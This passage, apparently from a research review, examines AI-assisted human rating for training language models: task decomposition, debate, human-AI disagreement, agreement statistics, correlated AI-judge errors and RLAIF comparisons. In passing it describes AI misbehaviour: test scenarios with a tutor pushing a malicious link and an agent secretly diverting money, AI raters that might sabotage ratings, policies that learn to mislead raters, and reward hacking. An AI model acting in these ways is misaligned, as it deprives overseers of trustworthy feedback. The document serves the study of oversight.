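FACTS Search is the clearest case of useful cooperation. Its questions often require several separate lookups, and people could do the ones the AI was unsure about. Even so, the gain over unassisted people was only two questions. People contributed little to the gain on story questions, because the AI answered 99.5% of the subtasks itself and the final accuracy only matched the AI's accuracy alone. The improvement on Humanity's Last Exam was also two questions.

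The method failed on every suspicious-behaviour item because the AI left out the question people were supposed to answer. In one gardening conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. Nobody had to decide whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the subtasks covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The AI answered all of them with high confidence.

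According to the paper's introduction, subtasks improved accuracy on the low-confidence items, but its detailed results show that accuracy fell overall, from 28.4% to 26.3% for individuals and from 35.2% to 29.5% for majority votes. Excluding the 17 suspicious-behaviour items, subtasks led to correct answers on 36 of the remaining 105, compared with 34 for unassisted people. Better instructions might fix the failure on deception, such as having the AI check whether each part of a conversation fits the assistant's stated goal. The researchers also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, so that they can still judge how it develops.

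The science questions suggest a different weakness. Many required people to consider several technical constraints together, and the raters weren't experts. The AI sometimes gave confident but wrong answers to every subtask, and the final step couldn't catch the errors.

### The pattern across hundreds of experiments

These mixed results are typical of research on people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.64 (roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

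When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which the AI was about equally accurate on three tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%.

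This would explain why routing and assistance can work together. The AI was more accurate than people across the DeepMind dataset as a whole, which is the unfavourable case, but routing selected sentences on which people were more accurate. Evidence then raised their accuracy further, at least before they had much practice. In the broader study, the favourable case never arose, because people weren't more accurate than the AI even on the low-confidence items.

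The comparison also depends on the task. Human-AI combinations tended to lose accuracy when people chose between a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as raters usually do. They did better when people created something, such as text or images, although this average gain (*g* = 0.19) could be due to chance. Showing the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since extended the analysis to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled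 different parts of the work, which is encouraging for dividing work into subtasks in general, despite the failure described above. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone.

AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for this newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The associations with explanations and divided work may also reflect other differences between experiments. The main result is more credible than those associations because it broadly agrees with the conventional 2024 review.

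### Learning when to trust the AI

Raters can't learn when an AI is unreliable if they never find out which of its answers were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study had a single session with about 30 items, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

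In studies that showed AI explanations, human-AI combinations without feedback did worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.31). Combinations with feedback did better (*g* = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can learn how well it predicts a correct answer. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so some other difference between the studies may explain the result.

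Participants in the trial by Bowman and colleagues saw the right answer after every question, which may help explain the complementary performance. They could also question the assistant, whereas DeepMind's raters read a fixed output. The trial was too small to separate the effects of these two features.

A developer could mix items with golden labels into the raters' work and show them the correct answers afterwards. What raters learned would carry over to the other items only if the AI made similar mistakes there. That is doubtful when the golden labels cover easier cases, or when training has taught a policy to produce errors that the labelled items don't contain.

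### Letting two AIs argue

Debate is meant to protect raters from a persuasive AI by having a second AI argue against it. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. When that answer is wrong, nobody points out the adviser's mistakes, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to do so.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with advice from a single adviser, using both human and AI advisers. With human advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing a single adviser (p = 0.04). Dishonest human advisers working alone deceived judges 40% of the time. With AI advisers, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after hearing a single adviser, but the difference was not significant.

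Debate did not help when the debaters were AIs, partly because AIs were much worse than people at defending wrong answers, so a dishonest AI adviser did less damage. AIs may not stay this weak at it, since frontier models could out-persuade elite debaters in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

A more recent experiment did find a benefit from AI debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing either an AI debate or a single AI adviser. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Among people with mainstream beliefs, debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points and the single adviser lowered it by 7.5. The single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, while debate brought their confidence closer to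 their accuracy.

A single adviser that may be arguing for a falsehood is a low standard to compare debate against. A developer choosing how to help raters would also want to know whether debate beats an assistant that tries to be right, or a simple list of evidence. In the DeepMind study, debate did worse than the evidence. Raters who saw the debate were right on 64.9% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 73.3% for those who saw quotations (p = 0.003). The raters who saw the debate didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit when it was right either, and may have ignored it.

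That was a weak version of debate because the AI had not been trained to argue for both sides, neither output responded to the other, and raters had to read twice as much text as with the next longest kind of help. Jain and colleagues also conclude from earlier experiments that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Their raters could search the web, which reduced the AI's information advantage. Debate may therefore be more useful when raters cannot look things up, such as when an agent has read thousands of files that no person has time to open.

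## What to do when human and AI raters disagree

Even a human rater with good evidence will sometimes disagree with the AI. The developer must then decide which label to train on, and the best choice depends on why they disagree.

### Four causes of a disagreement

When human and AI raters disagree, either may have made a mistake, or the question may be ambiguous enough for both answers to be reasonable. The raters may also both understand the item but value different things. If a user asks for feedback on a poor business plan, for example, one rater may prefer a blunt answer and the other a tactful one.

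A few simple checks help to tell these causes apart. A careless mistake usually disappears when the same rater judges the item again, and checking a source or running a test should expose a factual mistake. If neither settles the matter, the developer can ask more people. When almost all of them take one side, the other side is probably wrong. An even split suggests an ambiguous question or different values. If people had only read the question differently, clearer instructions should help them agree. People with different values will tend to stay divided, often by background or experience.

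*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from a dataset of compared summaries. Twenty-two people split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a question about a road trip, but all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. The researchers who created the dataset agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, where guessing would give 50%. After discussion, they agreed on about 95%. Most of their disagreements therefore came from something discussion could fix, such as an overlooked detail, although colleagues may also give way to whoever sounds most certain.

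Whether an item looks ambiguous also depends on how the developer asks about it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses, once by scoring each response and once by choosing between them. Two students judged each item. They disagreed strongly on about 10% of the scores and 13% of the choices, but only a quarter of the disputed items were the same in both formats. With two raters per item, chance probably explains some of that mismatch. The overlap between the items people disputed and those on which pairs of small language models disagreed was even smaller, under 7%, so a developer can't rely on disagreement between such models to find the questions that divide people.

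### Who is likelier to be right

When the label is yes or no, exactly one side of a disagreement is right. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, the person's is $h$, and their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was 87.7% accurate and individual people were 75.1% accurate. If their errors were independent, the AI and a person would disagree on about 31% of sentences. The AI would be right in about 70% of those disagreements (21.8% of all sentences, compared with 9.2% for the person).

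On the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. By the same formula, the majority vote would be right in about 62% of disagreements on these sentences. A single unassisted rater from the second wave, with 67.3% accuracy, would be right in 57%. The developer should therefore use accuracy figures that match the kind of item in dispute and the kind of human label available, whether one person's or a vote.

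### When both make the same mistakes

People and AI rarely make independent errors, because some items are hard for everyone and some falsehoods convince almost anyone. In the table, the two accuracies are still those from the fact-checking study, but the share of sentences that both raters get wrong is an assumed 8% instead of the 3% expected if their errors were independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
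|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 3% | 8% |
| They disagree | 31% | 21% |
| AI right when they disagree | 70% | 80% |
| Both right when they agree | 96% | 90% |

Shared errors make the more accurate rater a safer choice in a disagreement, but they also make agreement less reassuring.

Shared errors were common in the study across many kinds of task. The people and the AI were both wrong on about 22% of items, and a check that looks only at disagreements could have missed many of those. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, compared with about 15.5% if their errors had been independent. When only one side was right, it was the AI 76% of the time, compared with 69% if errors had been independent.

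### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, can look high for uninteresting reasons. If both raters call 90% of sentences accurate, they will agree on 82% even if they choose the sentences at random. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two such raters who agree on 88% of sentences have a kappa of 0.33. If each had called half of the sentences accurate, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76. By a common convention, a kappa above 0.6 indicates substantial agreement, and one above 0.8 indicates almost perfect agreement.

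Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Both measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the level expected by chance.

Correlation is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement. If a judge ranks responses as people do but scores each one slightly too low, its scores may correlate almost perfectly with theirs but rarely match them. None of these statistics measures correctness, since two raters who believe the same false claims can agree perfectly.

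### How closely AI judges match people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents and other texts. The judges and three trained people compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it as wrong, partly right or fully right. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.801.

Han and colleagues set aside 18 AI judges whose scores correlated too weakly with the human raters' average. They counted a remaining judge as human-like if its average kappa with the human raters was within one standard deviation of the human raters' own average, and 23 judges met this standard. Four more agreed with the human raters unusually well, with an average kappa above this range. Han and colleagues call these four super-consistent and caution that they may be more reliable or may simplify difficult judgements.

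Little separates the super-consistent judges from the human-like ones. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, and one judge with a kappa of 0.804 counted as super-consistent while another with 0.806 counted as human-like. The judges were also given the right answer, which raters of difficult outputs usually don't have.

AI judges matched people less well on legal reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared its reasoning with the court's and rated how comprehensive each step was. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. But each AI judge's ratings correlated only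 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were consistent with one another but weren't a valid replacement for people.

The students disagreed less than their agreement score of 0.09 suggests, since 87% of their ratings were within a point of each other. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. The effect was stronger when students only had to say whether a step was present. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.14 because they almost always said yes.

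The students' low alpha also limits what the comparison can show about the AI judges. By a standard formula from test theory, even a perfect judge of what the students were trying to measure would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of three such raters. The AI judges' greater consistency didn't extend to conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11. On comprehensiveness, both groups ranked the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. The study gives good reason to check AI judges against people before relying on their scores, but it can't establish which group judged the reasoning better.

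### How many opinions a panel of AI raters is worth

AI judges may agree because they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this called CAPA, which has the same form as kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average chance that two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, given the probability each assigns to every option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that chance would be if the models were independent but put the same average probability on the correct option. Two models that pick different wrong options count as disagreeing, whereas a simple tally of shared errors would treat them as alike.

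Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, because the preference extended beyond model families. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

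Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much such similarity costs a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge reached 71.8%. On two other datasets the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges would almost never be wrong together.

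Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items that those people had disagreed on, so some of the panel's shared errors may be defensible minority readings.

Later results also suggest that AI judges share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier models from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge, confidently disagreed with the dataset's label. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models matched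 the decision model's verdict. If some of the labels were mistaken, however, the models may have been right in those cases.

A person may be a more useful check on an AI judge than a second AI judge, even if the person is less accurate, because the person's mistakes are more likely to differ from the first judge's.

### When people disagree for good reasons

Human raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than error. Annotators who know a community may read a post differently from those who don't, as in the example of gang-related posts, and researchers have found that people's disagreements about what sentences mean are partly systematic. Standard reward modeling nevertheless assumes that all raters share one set of preferences.

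Suppose 70% of raters always prefer tactful feedback and 30% always prefer blunt feedback. Averaging their labels gives the tactful response a reward about 0.85 higher than the blunt one. The gap would be the same if every rater mildly preferred tact and chose it 70% of the time, so the reward model can't distinguish a divided population from an undecided one. If the starting policy is tactful half the time, training with a penalty strength of 0.25 makes it tactful about 97% of the time, so the people who want blunt feedback get it in about 3% of conversations.

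Dsouza and Kovatchev cite a 2023 argument by Siththaranjan and colleagues that combining preferences in this way favours the majority and ignores minorities. They also describe a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues that infers hidden differences between users and lets the reward depend on them. It improved on existing approaches by 10% to 25%. The method suits differences in style better than differences about facts, because a reward fitted to each user's choices could also learn which users like having their false beliefs confirmed.

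Using an AI rater as a tiebreaker would hide these divisions too. If people split evenly on whether a response should be tactful or blunt, the AI would decide for everyone, although it has no better access to the right answer.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

When one person and one AI disagree on a label, the developer can't settle it by majority vote. If the developer knows nothing else about the item, the best rule is to follow whichever rater is more accurate on that kind of item.

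Adding a second human rater can change which side to trust. At the accuracies in the fact-checking study, two people who agree against the AI would be right about 56% of the time if everyone's errors were independent. Errors shared by the two people would reduce this advantage and could reverse it. Adding more AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, and weighting their votes doesn't solve the problem. Kohli found that established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. In other research, a method that models the connections between judges reduced errors in combined ratings by up to 25%. Hossain and colleagues recommend first using trusted examples to choose the voting method, because errors shared by most judges require a different method from errors concentrated in a small group.

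Sending disputed items to an expert can improve accuracy more, at a higher cost. In the fact-checking example with independent errors, the expert would receive 31% of sentences. If the expert were right on 95% of those, overall accuracy would rise from the AI's 87.7% to about 95%. With the shared errors assumed earlier, it would reach only 91%, because the expert would never see the 8% of sentences on which both raters made the same mistake. An expert who also checks a random sample of agreements can estimate how many errors the two raters share.

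The expert should see the reasons for each label and, where possible, not know which came from the AI. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* proposes related safeguards for scientific reviewing. Someone other than the critic would make the decision based on a critique, a second evaluator would check the critique's support, and the authors under review could challenge it. The paper argues for these rules but does not test them on training data. In labeling, separating the critic from the decision would keep a confident critique from automatically becoming a label.

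When raters disagree about a fact, checking outside evidence is often better than getting another opinion. Running a program or finding the original source can settle the question without anyone having to decide which rater is more credible. These checks can't settle whether a tactful answer is better than a blunt one, and passing a few tests doesn't prove that a program is correct.

When the disagreement is about values, the developer can keep every label, along with information about who gave it. Discarding disputed items is simpler, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found that removing the most disputed 10% to 13% raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, from below 0.5 to at least 0.7. But removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement, and it may also remove the items on which a minority's preferences matter most. Which disputed comparisons help a reward model learn is a separate question.

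A small set of trusted human labels can also correct the average of a much larger set of AI labels. Suppose an AI labels 80% of 100,000 sentences accurate. On a random sample of 1,000, it labels 81% accurate, while trusted raters label 74% accurate. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 80% gives an estimate of 73% for the whole set. This corrects the average without identifying which labels are wrong, so it is more useful for evaluating a policy than for training one. It also saves less human work than it seems to. According to Kohli, a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues shows that when the AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

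### Should people have the final word?

If a person overruled the AI in every disagreement, the final label would always be the person's. In the fact-checking study, this would have lowered accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. Jain and colleagues still expect people to remain essential to oversight, for reasons of capability, values and trust.

AI abilities are uneven, so people may still have some abilities that AI raters lack, even when the AI does better on average. A policy that has learned to exploit an AI rater's weakness may not fool a person. But policies can learn to fool people too, and human advantages may shrink until they are hard to find, as they already were across many kinds of task in the study. Differences in ability therefore justify asking people only where they measurably improve the result.

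The argument from values for siding with human raters holds even if they are no more skilled than the AI. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the authority on human preferences, which keep changing, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in an entirely new situation without asking them. But a paid rater's quick verdict may misrepresent the rater's own values, and a small group can't represent everyone. People's answers also change with the wording of a question or the arguments they have just heard. A critic could add that if an AI can predict a human committee's decision, there is no need to convene the committee. But the prediction would still need checking against real decisions, especially in new situations, where there are no earlier decisions to learn from.

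Trust matters because a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. People can do this too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people. However, a person who can't evaluate an output may also fail to notice that its rating was sabotaged. Giving that person the final say would add little protection, and each mistaken correction would make the training data worse.

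The objections are strongest against giving people the last word on every label, and weaker against letting them decide what the raters should value, audit the AI raters and withdraw any that prove unreliable. Jain and colleagues expect human involvement to shift toward these roles. Even if AI raters did all the routine rating, people would still supply data to train them, judge their performance and write the rules they apply.

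### When nobody has a golden label

Estimating how likely the human or the AI is to be right requires accuracy figures, which come from golden labels. Jain and colleagues expect these labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think there may already be no good way to get them in some areas, such as moral reasoning.

Errors in golden labels can also make the worse of two raters look better. Suppose the golden labels are right 95% of the time, and an AI rater with independent errors is right 99% of the time. That AI would agree with about 94% of the labels. An AI that made exactly the same mistakes as the labellers would be right only 95% of the time, but it would agree with every label.

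Disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can be, even when there is no answer key. If two raters give different answers to 30% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 30%, and they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this reasoning by finding every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including sets with correlated errors. This can show that a claimed level of accuracy is impossible, but not which rater is at fault. Nor does agreement prove accuracy, since two raters who always agree could both be wrong every time.

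Peer reviewers face a similar problem, since nobody can verify a paper's importance when deciding whether to publish it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* proposes limiting the influence of judgements that haven't passed a check and keeping them open to reversal. A developer could likewise give disputed labels less weight in training and record their sources, so that it can remove them if later evidence shows a rater was wrong.

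## Whether models trained on AI-assisted feedback are better

AI help can make ratings more accurate without improving the model trained on them. For the policy to improve, the reward model has to learn the improvement from the labels and keep scoring correctly when the policy writes responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Its scores also have to move the policy towards better responses quickly enough to matter. Most studies of rater assistance measure only the ratings, so they don't show whether the trained model improves.

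### From better ratings to a better reward

Suppose AI help raises raters' accuracy on some comparisons from 75% to 85%, and their errors are random in both cases. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the right and wrong answers grows from 1.1 to 1.7. But the reward model already preferred the right answer at 75%, so if the reward measured only correctness, the developer could have got the same policy from the old labels by dividing the KL penalty's strength by about 1.6. The extra accuracy matters more when correctness competes with something raters judge easily, such as polish, and most when it turns a majority for the wrong answer into a majority for the right one.

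AI assistance can also make raters more accurate but the reward model worse. Suppose unassisted raters are right 70% of the time on every kind of claim. A reward model trained on enough of their labels will prefer the true claim in every case. Now suppose a fifth of the claims are medical, and assisted raters always follow a mistaken AI on those but are right on all the others. Their accuracy is 80%, but the reward model learns to prefer false medical claims.

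### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Training then moves the policy towards responses that may be rare or absent in those comparisons, so Liu and colleagues caution that held-out accuracy can't guarantee a good policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this with experiments. Reward models that were accurate on responses from a public dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own responses produced poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Helping raters judge an older model's responses may therefore do little to improve the current model.

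Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. A reward model that scores two responses 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them the same way as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but the second gives the policy a training signal 40 times as strong. In the same experiments, accuracy alone did not reliably predict how much the policy improved. The best predictor of the gain in true reward was a combination of accuracy and reward variance (how widely the scores spread across the policy's own responses).

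Results also depend on how the developer uses the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a reward model's score on that benchmark strongly predicts how well it picks the best of several finished responses. In reinforcement learning, results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family.

A developer can make a reward more robust without improving any rating. One method that Liu and colleagues describe subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The reward becomes $\hat r - \lambda s$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $s$ measures its uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the opening example, Response C was wrong but scored 6, while the good Response A scored 2. Suppose the scores from several reward models vary widely for C, giving it an uncertainty of 5, but only slightly for A, giving it 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$,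 C now gets 1 and A gets 1.5. The method fails if all the reward models learned the same mistake from the same assisted raters, because their scores for C would then be similar and the penalty would be small.

### Errors that do no harm

Some rating errors have little effect on the policy, and a few help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which responses gain probability during training. In their simplest case, training pushes each response up or down by its current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. A common, middling response can therefore gain probability much faster than a rare, excellent one.

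The numbers in this example are invented. The flawed reward matches the true one except that it gives the mediocre response 0 instead of 0.5.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Push from true reward | Push from flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | +0.008 | +0.010 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.5 | +0.102 | −0.003 |
| Poor | 69% | 0 | −0.110 | −0.007 |

The true reward pushes the policy toward the mediocre response 12 times as strongly as toward the excellent one, and the policy may stall there for a long time. Only the excellent response becomes more likely under the flawed reward. Shang and colleagues prove that such stalls can last arbitrarily long. They also show that rewarding partly correct answers can slow training when the policy produces them far more often than fully correct ones. This is a risk for any method that gives partial credit, including fine-grained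 rewards and rubrics.

An error in scoring a response usually does little harm if the response scores below the policy's starting average, unless it is actually among the best. An error also has little effect if the starting policy almost never gives the response, but the proof guarantees this only below a starting probability that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Response C, which began at 1%, eventually took over the policy when the KL penalty was weak.

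Correcting some rating errors is therefore more useful than correcting others. Shang and colleagues developed versions of the accuracy measure that give more weight to harmful errors. With Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak. The proofs cover a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and receives exact training updates.

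### AI labels against human labels

The most direct way to test whether better feedback gives a better policy is to train policies on different feedback and compare them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, choose between pairs of responses from existing datasets of human preferences. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation and giving harmless ones.

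People then ranked the policies' outputs in about 2,000 sets, with three people judging each set. The figures in brackets are estimates for outputs of equal length.

| How often people preferred the first policy | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels over starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels over starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

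Neither policy was significantly better than the other on these tasks. Their summaries were over a fifth longer than the starting model's, which explains much of their advantage over it on summaries. On the third task, people judged 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training. A policy that refused every request would also score well on that measure.

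Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 per comparison at 2023 prices, against $0.67 for a human label. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no further benefit. A policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues thought other combinations might work better, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human judgements of the resulting policy.

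These results concern small models on tasks that people could judge unaided, and no person rated with AI help. On two of the tasks, the final measure was people's preferences. Since RLHF can teach a policy to mislead its raters, a preference for its summaries is weaker evidence than a check of their facts. Lee and colleagues used an AI judge to help choose which version of each policy to test, which may have favoured versions that an AI judge rates highly. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of label led to a meaningful improvement after the correction for length.

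### What the comparison shows about the links

The reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks. For helpful answers, they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8%. Yet the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model were equally good. The held-out choices came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model could do well on them partly by learning those annotators' habits.

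Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of improving only the AI labels. On summaries, a detailed prompt that asked the AI rater to reason before answering raised its agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%. The reward model trained on these labels was less accurate, at 74.2% instead of 77.9%, but people preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time, or about 55% after the correction for length. A developer who chose between the two sets of labels by reward model accuracy would have ended up with the policy people preferred less often.

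A much larger change in the labels had less visible effect. When Lee and colleagues used an AI rater as small as the policy, the rater's agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the policy's win rate over the starting model fell only from 71% to 68%. Both win rates were 59% after the correction for length. This may be because a weak starting model is easy to beat, so comparing policies with it can hide differences between them. The figures also vary between comparisons, since the detailed prompt gave a win rate over the starting model of 71% in the main results and 67% in the prompt experiment.

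The reward model may lose some of the information in the ratings. Lee and colleagues removed the reward model from the summarization task by having the small AI rater score each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The win rate over the starting model rose from 68% to 74%, or from 59% to 65% after the correction for length. The rater could judge responses that a fixed reward model had never seen, but it also scored single responses instead of comparing pairs, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

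### Mixed feedback since 2025

In 2025, Xu and colleagues trained better policies on partly corrected AI labels than on human labels alone. They measured accuracy by agreement with the human labels, so greater accuracy in that sense can't explain the result. The corrections came from human labels already in the datasets, so no one judged the difficult items for the study, with or without AI help.

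Ding and colleagues also improved policies by replacing selected AI labels, but the replacement labels came from simulated people. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical 2026 study by Xia and colleagues, which gives conditions under which a learner can recover what people prefer from many biased AI labels and a few good human ones. All three combine separate human and AI judgements.

### Training a weak grader on written feedback

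Sometimes experts can judge outputs well but can't judge nearly enough of them to train a policy. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether a weak AI grader could learn from a limited number of expert critiques and do most of the grading itself. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, using the weak grader's scores as the reward.
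2. Stop when more training no longer improves the outputs in the expert's view, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Have the expert write critiques of the policy's latest outputs and score them.
4. Use the critiques to update the grader, then continue training the policy.

The "expert" was a stronger model, not a person. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 judged 1,000-word stories written by Qwen3-8B. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI safety experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In both, the grader started as the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

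Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The average score the expert gave rose by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and by 18 for the plans. They treated these rises as the attainable gain and measured what share of it each method that needed fewer expert judgements recovered.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B (stories) | Haiku 4.5 (plans) |
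|---|---|---|
| Not updated | 8% | 39% |
| Given rubrics based on the critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Optimizing against the grader without updating it raised the stories' scores by about 3 points and the plans' by about 7 before over-optimization began. Rubrics helped the weaker model, but nearly all of the improvement came from the first rubric. For Haiku, rubrics did no better than the original grading prompt. Fine-tuning was far more effective on both tasks.

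Even the version of fine-tuning that uses twenty times fewer judgements would need about 7,500 for the stories. If people did this work, and each took 15 minutes to read a story and write a critique, it would take roughly 1,900 hours in total, or about a year of full-time work. Starting with too few critiques is also risky, since fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number at first made its scores agree less with the expert's.

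### Why fresh written feedback helped

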